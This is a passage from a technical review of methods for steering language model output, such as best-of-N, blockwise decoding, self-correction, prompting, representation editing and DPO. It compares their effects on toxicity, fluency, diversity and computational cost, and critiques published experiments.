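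The remaining failures of best-of-10 probably come from a few very bad prompts. If 76% of a prompt's continuations are toxic, all ten samples will be toxic about 6% of the time. If best-of-10 is run ten times on that prompt, there is a roughly even chance that at least one of the ten selected outputs is toxic. With N = 20, that chance would fall to 4%, so a few more samples might have closed much of the gap.

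SConE used far more computation than best-of-10. For every token it writes, it drafts 25 tokens after each of ten candidates, or 250 draft tokens in total. Best-of-10 generates 250 tokens for a whole 25-token answer. SConE therefore generates at least 25 times as much text, not counting its second sampling run and the revisions by ModernBERT. A comparison with equal amounts of generated text would have used best-of-250 or more. The paper names the graphics cards but gives no running times.

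The same classifier steered both methods and judged their outputs. SConE uses the classifier's gradient at every step, so it may gain more from the classifier's mistakes than best-of-10 does. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) reduces this risk by steering with its own toxicity predictor and grading the output with Perspective. Repeating the grading with an open classifier gave the same relative results.

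Ahmed and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, steering the model towards toxic text. This is a harder test of both methods because toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts are rare. Plain sampling produced at least one toxic continuation for 10% of the non-toxic prompts, best-of-10 for 37% and SConE for 88%. SConE's text was less fluent, with a perplexity of 23.9 over all prompts, compared with 14.0 for best-of-10. The gap between the methods is much larger here than in detoxification, as expected from the sampling arithmetic. The gap was small when the target property was common. In a test of staying on a given topic, the average topic score was 91.9% for plain sampling, 97.5% for best-of-10 and 99.1% for SConE.

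The paper's sentiment experiment is hard to use as evidence. In its table, best-of-10 raises the average positive-sentiment score only from 57% to 61%, but the plain samples vary so widely that the best of ten should score much higher. The text also gives different figures for best-of-10 from those in the table.

### Choosing block by block

Controlled Decoding offers a compromise between choosing tokens and choosing whole answers. The prefix scorer from Mudgal and colleagues, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer, can choose among short blocks as well as reweight each token:

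1. The base model samples K continuations of the current text, each M tokens long.
2. The prefix scorer scores the text with each continuation added.
3. The program keeps the best continuation, discards the others and starts again from there, until the answer is complete.

If a block is as long as the whole answer, this is best-of-N. With shorter blocks, a small K can allow about as much divergence as a much larger N while generating less text. The bound on the divergence is the earlier formula with K in place of N, multiplied by the number of blocks. For an answer of three blocks, K = 6 has a bound of 2.88 nats and requires generating 18 blocks, while best-of-50 has a bound of 2.93 nats and requires 150.

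Mudgal and colleagues found almost this equivalence when they rewarded longer replies. On a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, blockwise choice with K = 6 matched best-of-50 in length and divergence. But length is an unusually easy reward because a program can measure it without error.

The results were weaker for rewards that a model had to learn from human preferences. For helpful and harmless replies, a larger Google model compared the outputs with the base model's. It preferred the blockwise outputs clearly more often, while reweighting every token helped little. But neither blockwise version matched best-of-N at the same divergence, either on these replies or on summaries. The prefix scorers' lower accuracy is a likely reason. Larger blocks also gave a better trade-off, up to the 32 tokens that Mudgal and colleagues tested. This fits the explanation, because the scorer is then applied fewer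 times and to more text. However, when they applied the same prefix scorer to a larger base model without retraining the scorer, blockwise choice did about as well as best-of-N on helpfulness and harmlessness.

They also compared the two methods using four parallel samples at a time for each, starting from a model they had fine-tuned on preferences. The methods did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. This comparison matches the amount of generated text, but not the extra calls to the prefix scorer.

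More recently, *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) found that choosing among four 16-token blocks at a time gave a higher worst-case reward (the lowest of several reward scores) than best-of-16, while generating a quarter as much text. The test used 1,024 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, with answers of 256 tokens. The block method called the scorer 64 times per answer instead of 16, though the scorer can be much smaller than the base model. The bound on divergence from the base model is also much higher for blocks, at 10.2 nats compared with 1.8 for best-of-16, so part of the higher reward may come from moving further from that model. Mudgal and colleagues kept their own comparisons below 10 nats because they saw clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

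### Rewriting a finished answer

Best-of-N discards answers that are nearly right. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) train a second model, the corrector, to rewrite such answers instead. Unlike a left-to-right decoder, a corrector can remove an early word that committed the sentence to an error.

Training the corrector requires a score for finished texts but no human edits. The program collects many outputs for each prompt and pairs a worse one with a better one, favouring pairs in which the score improves a lot and the wording changes little. The corrector learns to turn the worse text in each pair into the better one. The program then adds the corrector's rewrites to the collection and repeats the cycle.

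For toxicity, GPT-2 Large wrote the drafts and a fine-tuned copy of it made up to three corrections. The test used 10,000 non-toxic prompts with 25 continuations each:

| | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 0.520 | 11.31 |
| With corrections | 0.171 | 0.026 | 11.81 |
| With corrections and feedback | 0.156 | 0.020 | 11.86 |

The corrections removed most of the toxicity and hardly affected fluency, although distinct-2 fell from 0.85 to 0.80. In the last row, the corrector also received feedback from Perspective on which kind of toxicity to reduce, such as profanity. The same corrector worked on larger models without retraining. It lowered GPT-3's toxicity, apparently measured as toxicity probability, from 0.182 to 0.025.

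Perspective both provided the training signal and graded the results, so this experiment has the circularity that Hartmann and colleagues criticise. It also lacks a comparison with best-of-4, which would generate about as much text as a draft and three corrections. If all prompts carried the same risk, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.520 would mean that 2.9% of its continuations were toxic, and all four would be toxic less than once in a million attempts. Real prompts vary in risk, but best-of-4 would probably still have been a strong baseline. Without the feedback, the corrector doesn't need the verifier after training, which is useful when the verifier is an outside service that may close, as Perspective soon will.

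Welleck and colleagues also timed their method on the CommonGen keyword task. A draft took 0.20 seconds and covered 91.4% of the keywords, and corrections raised this to 94.6% in 0.80 seconds. NeuroLogic A\*esque search covered 97.8% but took 19.24 seconds, while the simpler NeuroLogic search, without lookahead, covered 97.7% in 2.04 seconds. The corrector was therefore the fastest way to improve on the draft, but both searches covered more keywords.

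### When to steer earlier

Choosing among finished answers is hard to improve on when the answers are short and usually satisfy the constraint. A few samples almost always include a good one, and the verifier can score the complete text. This applies to detoxifying a model that is rarely toxic, except on the few prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text.

Steering a model before it finishes an answer helps when good answers are rare. They can be rare when answers are long, even if each part is easy to get right. Suppose an answer has ten blocks and each has a 50% chance of being acceptable, regardless of the earlier blocks. Only one answer in 1,024 is then acceptable throughout, so best-of-N needs more than 3,000 complete answers, or 30,000 blocks, for a 95% chance of finding one. Sampling eight versions of each block and keeping an acceptable one before moving on succeeds 96% of the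 time and takes 80 blocks.

The example assumes that the scorer recognises a bad block as soon as the model has written it. If the scorer makes many mistakes, more search may not help. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of search methods for reasoning, identifies computation and reward quality as the two main obstacles and warns that extra search can lower accuracy when rewards are imperfect. Scoring can also use up the computation that earlier steering was meant to save. *Saffron-1* (2025) proposes a search method for safety. It attributes much of existing tree search's inefficiency to calling a reward model separately for every candidate token, and introduces a reward model that can replace these separate calls.

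Faithful answers may be common and still difficult to identify. In Wan and colleagues' XSum test, over 40% of the beam search summaries had no factual errors, so ten independent attempts at a typical article should nearly always include one without errors. Yet reranking ten summaries raised the error-free share by only six percentage points. Beam search tends to produce similar summaries, and the faithfulness metrics can miss errors, so reranking more summaries would probably have helped less than using more varied ones or a better verifier.

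Best-of-N also makes the user wait until the answers are complete, whereas a blockwise method can show each block as soon as it has chosen it. But once the user has seen a block, the program can't replace it without the user noticing if the rest of the answer goes wrong.

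## Prompting and fine-tuning compared with decoding control

Developers can also change the prompt or the weights before generation starts. The model then generates text as usual, with no satisfaction score at each step. Researchers built many of the early detoxification methods for GPT-2, which was not trained to follow instructions. Developers can now ask a model to be polite, so decoding control is worth using only if it works better than prompting or improves results when combined with it.

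### Inviting toxicity in order to suppress it

GPT-2 doesn't reliably follow instructions, but it tends to continue a text in the manner its opening suggests. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, use this tendency in reverse. They put a sentence in front of the prompt announcing that the text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. This makes toxic words more probable, which tells the decoder what to suppress. At each step, the program:

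1. Runs the base model on the prefix.
2. Runs it again with the announcement in front of the prefix.
3. Subtracts each token's second probability from its first.
4. Scales down every token with a negative difference, leaves the others alone, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

If Δ is the difference for token v, the new probability is proportional to α(Δ) × p(v | prefix), where α is a number between 0 and 1. The simplest choice sets α to 0 whenever Δ is negative, but this gives some ordinary text zero probability, which makes it impossible to compute perplexity. A gentler function is more practical.

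Suppose the announcement raises the probability of "such" after "My boss is" from 0.60 to 0.88, so Δ is −0.28. The simplest rule would ban "such". With an illustrative α = exp(10Δ), its probability would fall to 0.08, compared with 0.45 under exact reweighting.

Because Δ is a difference and not a ratio, it is most sensitive to common words. If the announcement made a slur ten times as probable, from 0.001 to 0.01, Δ would be only −0.009, and the same function would reduce the slur's weight by only 9%, whereas "such" becomes only about 1.5 times as probable and loses 94% of its weight. A larger multiplier would suppress the slur more, but it would also suppress more ordinary words. DExperts avoids this problem by dividing by the probability under a toxic model, but that model must be trained separately, whereas self-debiasing gets a substitute by prompting with a sentence.

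The method works only if the base model has learned what toxic text looks like. Schick and colleagues tested this by asking models whether a sentence contained each of six attributes that Perspective scores, such as threats and profanity. They compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as Tu and colleagues do for their yes-or-no score. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance. The largest GPT-2 agreed with Perspective 72.7% of the time, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, agreed 87.3% of the time. For each attribute, the test used the 10,000 sentences most likely to have it and the 10,000 least likely, so it left out most borderline cases and probably overstates accuracy on ordinary text. Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, and removing the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" sharply lowered it for almost every model.

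Schick and colleagues prefer this approach to lists of banned words because a model can write something hateful with harmless words, and the lists also block innocent text. One published list bans "tied up" and "make me some". They add that the models they tested were far from able to eliminate biased text.

### Asking an instruction-tuned model

The most direct comparison of prompting with decoding control comes from Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*. They tested three models with about seven billion parameters each, Mistral, Falcon and MPT, in both the original and the instruction-tuned versions. For toxicity, each method continued 50 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts once. Three paid raters then scored every continuation from 1 to 10, with higher scores for less toxic text:

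| Version and method | Mistral | Falcon | MPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, greedy decoding | 6.48 | 6.36 | 6.24 |
| Original, FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.12 | 7.26 |
| Original, NeuroLogic A\*esque | 7.42 | 6.94 | 7.40 |
| Instruction-tuned, FUDGE | 7.35 | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned, NeuroLogic A\*esque | 7.48 | not tested | not tested |
| Instruction-tuned, asked to avoid toxicity | 7.86 | 7.69 | 7.83 |
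| Instruction-tuned, asked and given two examples | 7.72 | 7.76 | 7.70 |

Continuations written by one of the researchers scored 7.92. Prompting came close to that score, and both kinds of prompt beat every decoding method in all three model families. Ashok and Póczos did no prompt engineering, so a more carefully written instruction might have scored higher.

For Falcon and MPT, the prompted model is instruction-tuned and the controlled model is not, so either the prompt or the tuning could explain the difference. The Mistral results suggest that the prompt explains it, because FUDGE and NeuroLogic A\*esque scored about the same on Mistral with and without instruction tuning.

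On Mistral, prompting scored 7.86 and NeuroLogic A\*esque 7.48, a difference of 0.38. The average standard deviation of the toxicity ratings is 0.43. If that is the spread of scores across the 50 prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.06 and the difference is well beyond what chance would explain. If it is the uncertainty of the averages, the difference could be noise, though the agreement across three model families makes this less likely. In either case, the decoding methods achieved most of the improvement that prompting did. Compared with greedy decoding on the original Mistral, NeuroLogic A\*esque gained 1.00 points and prompting gained 1.38.

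These ratings cover one continuation per prompt, whereas the standard toxicity test scores the worst of 25. With only one continuation, a method that fails once in a hundred attempts looks almost the same as one that never fails. The experiment therefore shows that prompting improves typical output, but not how often a prompted model still produces something toxic.

It also treats the two approaches as alternatives. No row combines an instruction with a decoding method, although a developer could easily use both. The instruction would change the base model's probabilities, and the decoder would then reweight them.

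Ashok and Póczos conclude that prompting consistently beats the decoding methods, but its lead varies across their other tasks. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, the best prompt beat the best decoding method by 0.58 points for positive sentiment, 0.68 for writing about world news and 0.52 for exciting stories. For sensational news writing, prompting and FUDGE were practically tied, at 7.20 and 7.18. They did not obtain results for FUDGE or NeuroLogic A\*esque on ironic stories because generation took too long.

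Structural constraints gave mixed results. The table shows the share of outputs that satisfied each constraint when the instruction-tuned Mistral continued RealToxicityPrompts:

| Constraint | Prompting | NeuroLogic A\*esque |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one sentence | 88% | 50% |
| Exactly two sentences | 92% | 100% |
| Exactly three sentences | 88% | 96% |
| One to five words | 72% | 5% |
| Exactly five words | 12% | 3% |
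| Exactly two verbs | 0% | 0% |

NeuroLogic A\*esque did better at two or three sentences, though if this test also used 50 prompts, each lead is only four outputs. Both methods did badly on exact counts of words and verbs. This is a weakness of these particular methods, since decoders based on hidden Markov models can fully enforce such rules.

A model can also satisfy a constraint with a continuation that doesn't fit the prompt. When asked for a positive continuation of "And ignorance of them contributes", the instruction-tuned Mistral wrote "to the overall quality of life", which is positive but makes no sense. FUDGE's continuation, about the corruption of manners, fit the prompt but wasn't positive. The raters scored sentiment and fluency, and neither score directly measures whether a continuation fits the prompt.

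Prompting does much worse on a model without instruction training. When Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large to imitate 76 characters, TRACE outperformed a role description in the prompt for the vast majority of them. The classifiers that steered TRACE also graded the results, which favours TRACE, but GPT-2 was unlikely to follow a role description well anyway.

### Removing toxic directions

A harmless prompt can still lead to a toxic continuation, so checking users' inputs is not enough. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, start from this point and conclude that developers should change the model's internal representations. The prompts in the title are users' inputs, and the paper doesn't test prompting as a method, so its results don't contradict those of Ashok and Póczos.

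The method works on h, the vector that the last layer produces just before the model calculates its next-token probabilities:

1. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts.
2. A classifier scores each continuation, then scores it again with each token masked in turn. If the score drops far enough, the program labels that token toxic.
3. For each toxic token, the program calculates the direction in which h would have to move to make that token more probable.
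4. A standard matrix decomposition finds the few directions that these movements have most in common.
5. During generation, the program removes part of h along those directions.

The new vector is h − βPh, where P is the projection onto the shared directions and β sets the strength of the subtraction. Singh and colleagues used β = 0.5 for Mistral 7B. Perplexity rose sharply when β was above about 0.7.

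Replacing the last layer's vector h with h − βPh is another way of reweighting tokens, although they present it as going deeper than methods that act on tokens. Each token v has an output vector w(v), and its logit is the dot product of w(v) and h. The replacement therefore multiplies the token's probability by exp(−β × w(v)·Ph), before rescaling. For each token, the score w(v)·Ph depends only on the current prefix.

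The directions are also closely tied to particular words. The direction that most increases a token's probability is w(v) minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output vectors. If most of the tokens labelled toxic are swear words, removing these directions acts somewhat like a soft list of banned words. This fits the paper's examples. Mistral completed "I'm starting to think she's full" with a swear word when uncontrolled, but under control it wrote "of it" and went on to discuss experts on the economy. The method suppressed the swear word but could not avoid the awkward opening that led to it.

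Singh and colleagues measured average toxicity with the open classifier Detoxify on the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. DETOX is an earlier method that edits a model's weights to remove toxic directions.

| | Mistral 7B | GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 50.4% | 50.9% | 54.3% |
| Directions removed | 31.4% | 36.2% | 53.9% |
| DETOX | 34.8% | 42.3% | 24.5% |
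| DETOX, directions removed | 29.7% | 34.0% | 24.6% |

The method clearly reduced toxicity on the two larger models but barely changed it on GPT-2 Medium. Singh and colleagues suggest that small models lack representations rich enough to edit. But DETOX more than halved toxicity on the same small model, so the cause is more likely their method, perhaps its choice of the last layer.

Accuracy on seven general tests, including common-sense questions, hardly changed. Mistral's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 9.2, but this doesn't measure the fluency of the detoxified output. One of the detoxified examples repeats "I'm a writer" three times, although Mistral without control also repeated itself.

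### Optimising the prompt's embeddings

TIDE, a 2026 method from Saglam and Kalogerias, adjusts the embeddings of the prompt's tokens without changing the words. Converting the adjusted embeddings back into tokens recovered the original prompt every time.

Let X be the embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation that the model writes from them. The program can't calculate how Φ changes with X, because Perspective gives only scores. It therefore adds random noise U to the embeddings, generates a new continuation, and compares the scores. Averaging over N such trials gives an estimated direction:

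g = average of [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ × U

Here μ sets the size of the noise. The program moves the embeddings further in the same direction if a change lowers toxicity and in the opposite direction if it raises toxicity. It repeats this for up to ten rounds and stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5.

The main test used 1,199 challenging prompts and a temperature of 0.1. On GPT-2 Large, the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 63.9% to 0.3%. The stopping rule accounts for much of this result, because it uses the same classifier and threshold as the measure. Average maximum toxicity, which is more informative, fell from 0.591 to 0.156, while RAD reached 0.209 at almost the same perplexity.

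Saglam and Kalogerias also rescored the outputs with Detoxify, which was not used in the optimisation. TIDE's lead over RAD shrank from 0.053 to 0.007 on GPT-2 Large, and was 0.004 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3 4B, TIDE kept a large lead, scoring 0.091 against RAD's 0.237. Part of TIDE's apparent advantage on GPT-2 therefore seems to come from fitting Perspective itself.

The comparison omits best-of-N, a natural baseline. With eight noisy trials per round and about three rounds, TIDE generates roughly 29 continuations for each GPT-2 output. At a temperature of 0.1, drawing 29 ordinary samples would help little because they would be nearly identical. Changing the embeddings is a useful way to get variety in that setting. A second experiment used a temperature of 1.0, where ordinary samples do vary. TIDE averaged eight continuations per trial, generated about 160 for each output, and reduced GPT-2's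 toxicity probability from 0.991 to zero. But even on a prompt where 80% of continuations are toxic, rejection sampling with the same classifier would find an acceptable one in five attempts on average.

Older methods also look weaker in the low-temperature test. DExperts cut toxicity probability only from 0.639 to 0.562, compared with a cut of three quarters in the original test. The prompts were harder, but the temperature may also matter. When one token has nearly all the probability, moderate reweighting seldom changes which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias give this explanation for the poor results of SASA, which left GPT-2's toxicity almost unchanged at control weights up to 100.

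### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning builds the preference for non-toxic text into the weights. The methods differ in what they learn from:

- **Domain training**, or DAPT, continues ordinary training on a chosen kind of text, here non-toxic web pages. The model learns to imitate these pages but never sees which continuations to avoid.
- **PPO** is a form of reinforcement learning, here with a reward for non-toxic text.
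- **Quark** labels texts with a special token for their level of reward. The model learns what text at each level looks like, and during generation the program asks for the highest level.
- **DPO** learns from pairs of texts in which one is preferable, without a separate reward model.

DPO follows from the reinforcement learning objective that Korbak and Perez interpret as Bayesian inference. Under that objective, the best model π gives each text a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where p is the base model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from p. Solving for the reward gives

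r(y) = β log [π(y) / p(y)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every continuation of a prompt, so it cancels when two continuations are compared. Putting this into the usual loss for preference pairs gives

−log σ( β log [π(preferred) / p(preferred)] − β log [π(rejected) / p(rejected)] )

Training can then adjust π directly, and a small β allows very large changes. With β = 0.1, the model fits a preference with 90% confidence only after shifting the relative probability of the two texts by a factor of about 3.5 billion. For texts of 20 tokens, that is a factor of three per token.

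DPO needs labels only for finished texts, so it avoids the difficulty of scoring prefixes. It could also improve faithfulness if a verifier compared complete answers with their source documents, but the model would learn the verifier's mistakes too. Training on human examples has a similar risk. The human-written summaries in XSum, for example, often include details that are not in the articles.

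### Testing TRACE's comparison

Weng and colleagues compare all four kinds of fine-tuning with decoding methods on GPT-2 Large and report that TRACE reduces toxicity most. Their table combines their own measurements with figures from earlier papers:

| Method | Figures | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | apparently new | 0.385 | 0.254 | 0.87 |
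| DAPT | copied | 0.428 | 0.360 | 0.84 |
| PPLM | copied | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.86 |
| DExperts | copied | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.84 |
| PPO | copied | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0.80 |
| Quark | copied | 0.196 | 0.035 | 0.80 |
| DPO | new | 0.180 | 0.026 | 0.76 |
| TRACE, sharpened | new | 0.163 | 0.016 | 0.85 |

In this table, PPLM and training on non-toxic text (DAPT) both appear to make GPT-2 more toxic because Perspective has changed. The PPLM and DAPT figures come from the DExperts paper, where plain GPT-2 Large scored 0.527 and 0.520. Compared with that baseline, PPLM was very slightly better, and DAPT cut toxicity probability by 0.16.

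The same changes make DExperts look much worse than TRACE. When Deng and Raffel rescored DExperts, its toxicity probability was 0.021. Their GPT-2 baseline almost exactly matches the one in TRACE's table, where TRACE scored 0.026 without sharpening and 0.016 with it, so the eightfold difference in that table nearly disappears. RAD, which the table omits, scored even lower in Deng and Raffel's test.

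The figures for PPO and Quark come from the Quark paper, and their perplexities may also be on a different scale from the 25.6 for plain GPT-2. They are 14.3 and 12.5, and Weng and colleagues suggest that such low values often indicate repetitive text. But Welleck, who also worked on Quark, reported a perplexity of 11.3 for plain GPT-2 Large in a later paper with the same toxicity test. If Quark's perplexities are on that scale, PPO and Quark raised perplexity by about 26% and 10%, which does not suggest repetition.

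DPO provides the soundest comparison with fine-tuning, because Weng and colleagues ran it themselves. On GPT-2 Large, DPO and unsharpened TRACE had the same toxicity probability, 0.026, and nearly the same average maximum toxicity. The difference was in diversity, where distinct-2 was 0.76 for DPO and 0.87 for TRACE. On Gemma 2B, TRACE led on toxicity too:

| Gemma 2B | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Distinct-2 |
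|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.359 | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| DPO | 0.222 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| TRACE | 0.189 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

If the runs are independent, the gap between 0.06 and 0.02 on 1,000 prompts is more than three standard errors, even after allowing for rounding. DPO's lower diversity also makes it look less toxic, because 25 similar continuations are less likely to include a toxic one than 25 varied ones.

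DPO reduced diversity far more than removing toxic text requires. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.254 would mean that only 1.2% of its continuations were toxic, and removing them should barely affect variety. But the entropy of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, fell by 24% under DPO, from 52.1 to 39.5, while under TRACE it was 52.5. In principle, DPO's objective preserves the relative probabilities of equally good texts, so the loss comes from how this model was trained or from preferences that favoured some harmless texts over others.

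The comparison includes only one DPO model for each base model. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model might have preserved more diversity but reduced toxicity less. DPO also does better in GPT-4o mini's ratings than on distinct-2. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o mini rated DPO's continuations on Gemma at 3.94 for fluency and 2.86 for diversity, compared with 3.72 and 2.94 for TRACE. Non-toxicity was almost the same, at 4.65 for DPO and 4.69 for TRACE.

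### Models that are already rarely toxic

Most of these experiments start from models that are toxic fairly often. Chat models with safety training may leave little to improve. Tu and colleagues found a toxicity probability of about 0.01 for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, which means that only about ten prompts in 1,000 lead to at least one toxic continuation. A method that halved this rate would prevent five failures, too few to distinguish from chance. Detecting the improvement at two standard errors would take about 2,400 prompts.

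Instruction training alone doesn't have this effect. In the same study, Falcon-7B-Instruct and Alpaca-7B had toxicity probabilities of 0.215 and 0.140. Even the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a toxicity probability of 0.892 on the challenging prompts before Ko and colleagues applied SASA. One reason may be that the test gives the model half a sentence to complete, while chat models learn to avoid toxic language mainly from conversations. Decoding control may therefore still help when a program uses such a model to continue other people's text, as in autocomplete.

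Singh and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can get around both safety instructions and alignment training. A decoder with a separate toxicity predictor has an advantage against such attacks because the predictor's score doesn't depend on whether the base model follows an instruction. But toxicity scores measure rudeness more than danger, so a polite set of instructions for a crime would pass. When Saglam and Kalogerias tested plain Llama 3.1 8B on AttaQ, a set of 1,402 prompts from research on safety vulnerabilities, it gave a toxic answer to only 10% of them.

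For faithfulness, the case for decoding control on newer models is weaker, since Tao and Agrawal found that Llama 3.1 8B used a helpful passage just as well without decoding control. Decoding control is still most clearly useful for enforcing exact rules. When asked to write exactly five words, the instruction-tuned Mistral did so only 12% of the time, whereas a decoder can count the words and enforce the limit.

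## What decoding control costs in time, fluency and diversity

Decoding control adds work at every token, and the amount depends mainly on where the satisfaction score comes from. By comparison, a short instruction in the prompt hardly slows a model down, and fine-tuning doesn't slow it at all once training is over.

### Work per token

In the toxicity experiment by Tu and colleagues, the program scores 50 candidates for each token it writes. A 20-token continuation therefore takes 1,000 scorings, and the full test, with 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts, takes 25 million. For each scoring, the model reads the candidate, a separator and about a dozen tokens of constraint text, so it processes roughly 14,000 tokens to write 20, even if the program caches its computation for the prefix.

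| Source of the score | Example | Extra work per token written |
|---|---|---|
| Base model scores each candidate | Tu and colleagues, toxicity | 50 scorings |
| Small predictor scores each candidate | RAD | 20 tokens through GPT-2 Small |
| Two extra language models | DExperts | two passes |
| Base model without the document | Context-aware decoding | one pass |
| Sampled futures | SConE | at least 250 draft tokens |
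| Table computed in advance | TRACE | one update of the hidden states |

The time implied by these counts depends largely on the size of the extra model. A model needs roughly one multiplication per parameter to process a token. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, so scoring RAD's 20 candidates with it takes about 2.5 billion multiplications. That is more than three times what GPT-2 Large needs per token, but only 4% of what LLaMA 65B needs. DExperts with two experts the size of GPT-2 Small adds about a third to the arithmetic of GPT-2 Large, whereas full-size experts triple it. When the base model is also the scorer, the relative overhead doesn't fall as the base model grows. Tu and colleagues suggest using a smaller tuned model as the scorer, or a smaller beam.

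TRACE's hidden Markov model has 4,096 states. Updating them and scoring all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens takes about 220 million multiplications, most of them in the step that links states to tokens. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large, so the same work takes about 1.1 billion multiplications, compared with about 2.5 billion for Gemma 2B itself. TRACE may therefore slow down small models with large vocabularies proportionally more.

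LTLA, the variant in which the base model sets the hidden state, adds almost nothing to this. Predicting a new hidden Markov model for each prefix would take much more computation because, as *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* points out, the work would grow with the square of the text's length. A 1,000-token text would need about 500,000 table steps instead of 1,000.

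### Measured times

Tu and colleagues timed their method against ordinary decoding under the same configuration, in seconds per example:

| Decoding | CommonGen | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 22.1 |
| Scored | 4.8 | 63.2 |

Scoring made decoding about five to six times slower than greedy decoding and three times slower than beam search. The comparison with beam search better isolates the time that scoring adds, because the method is itself a beam search. The method was still much faster than the paper's own implementation of NeuroLogic A\*esque, with similar keyword coverage.

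They describe the slowdown as nearly proportional to the beam size, k, since each step scores 2k candidates. The ELI5 experiments used a beam of five. The CommonGen timing probably did too, because their speed comparison with NeuroLogic A\*esque used five. The keyword results for the two smaller models, however, came from a beam of 20, and if time grows in proportion, they took nearly 20 seconds per sentence. They did not time the toxicity experiment, which used 50 candidates, but a similar extrapolation gives a slowdown of very roughly 20 times.

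Weng and colleagues list the time that several methods take relative to the base model alone. Most of the entries come from other papers:

| Method | Relative time | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 1.1 | Weng and colleagues |
| GeDi and DExperts | 2–3 | copied from Liu and colleagues |
| Long prompt with examples | about 3 | apparently Weng and colleagues |
| Mix and Match | 7.5 | copied from that method's own paper |
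| MuCoLa | 15–20 | copied from Kumar and colleagues |
| PPLM | 40 | copied from Liu and colleagues |

Mix and Match and MuCoLa both revise a whole text repeatedly. PPLM uses a classifier's gradient to adjust the base model's internal representations during generation. The LTLA paper repeats the copied rows and adds its own ratio of 1.14, so its agreement with the earlier table doesn't independently confirm those figures.

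Slowdown ratios measured on different hardware and software are precise enough to distinguish 1.1 from 15, but not 1.1 from 1.14. The larger ratios are consistent with the amount of computation involved. DExperts with full-size experts runs three models per token. MuCoLa takes up to 250 rounds, each with a forward and a backward pass, which is up to 12.5 rounds per token for a 20-token text. A more reliable ranking requires timing all the methods on the same machines. *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) does this, plotting toxicity against the time each method needs to generate 100 texts on a single graphics card.

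The ratio of 3 for prompting applies to long prompts, such as one with ten worked questions and answers. A one-sentence instruction adds far less time. The model processes the prompt only once, so the ratio should fall as the answer gets longer.

TRACE's decoding-time ratio of 1.1 applies to generating one text at a time. A graphics card then has idle capacity and can do much of the extra work in parallel. A busy service fills that capacity with other users' requests, so its overhead could differ.

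Memory can also limit control. Tu and colleagues had to cut the beam size from 20 to five for Falcon-40B, even with eight 40-gigabyte GPUs. Kumar and colleagues found that MuCoLa could handle up to 500 tokens because it stores one embedding per position. A version that stored a number for every vocabulary entry ran out of memory beyond 20 tokens.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

Fine-tuning has a high cost at the start and none per answer, so it becomes cheaper once a system has written enough answers. The number is

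(fine-tuning time − set-up time for decoding control) / extra time per answer

Weng and colleagues report that DAPT, which further trains the model on non-toxic text, takes 16 hours, and that GeDi's class models take five. DExperts takes between three minutes and 16 hours. TRACE takes 18 hours to sample ten million texts from GPT-2 Large and two hours to fit the hidden Markov model to them, both on one GPU. After that, each new constraint takes at most ten seconds, excluding the time to label the training texts.

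As an illustration, suppose the base model writes an answer in one second, every hour of computation costs the same, and fine-tuning takes 16 hours per constraint:

| Decoding control | Set-up | Extra time per answer | Fine-tuning is cheaper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored beam search | none | 3.8 s | 15,000 answers |
| GeDi, at a ratio of 2.5 | 5 hours | 1.5 s | 26,000 answers |
| TRACE, one constraint | 20 hours | 0.1 s | the first answer |
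| TRACE, five constraints | 20 hours | 0.1 s | 2.2 million answers |

In the ELI5 timings, scoring adds 53 seconds to each answer, so fine-tuning would save time overall after about 1,100 answers. TRACE is worth its set-up time when many constraints share one base model, because fine-tuning for five constraints would take 80 hours and produce five sets of weights.

These hours come from different machines, and DAPT is one of the weaker ways to reduce toxicity, so the table is only a guide to orders of magnitude. TRACE's set-up could also be much shorter, because sampling takes nine tenths of the time and one million samples worked almost as well as ten million on Gemma 2B. But sampling from a larger model takes longer, and the developer has to repeat it for each new base model.

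### The control weight

The earlier example of a sentence that must contain "snow" shows how a large control weight can damage the text. The base model has written "I drive my car during the", and the candidates now include "snow" itself, with an invented probability of 0.001:

| Next word | Log probability | R | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| summer | −1.20 | −2.4 | **−3.60** | −6.00 | −25.20 |
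| winter | −1.90 | −2.0 | −3.90 | **−5.90** | −21.90 |
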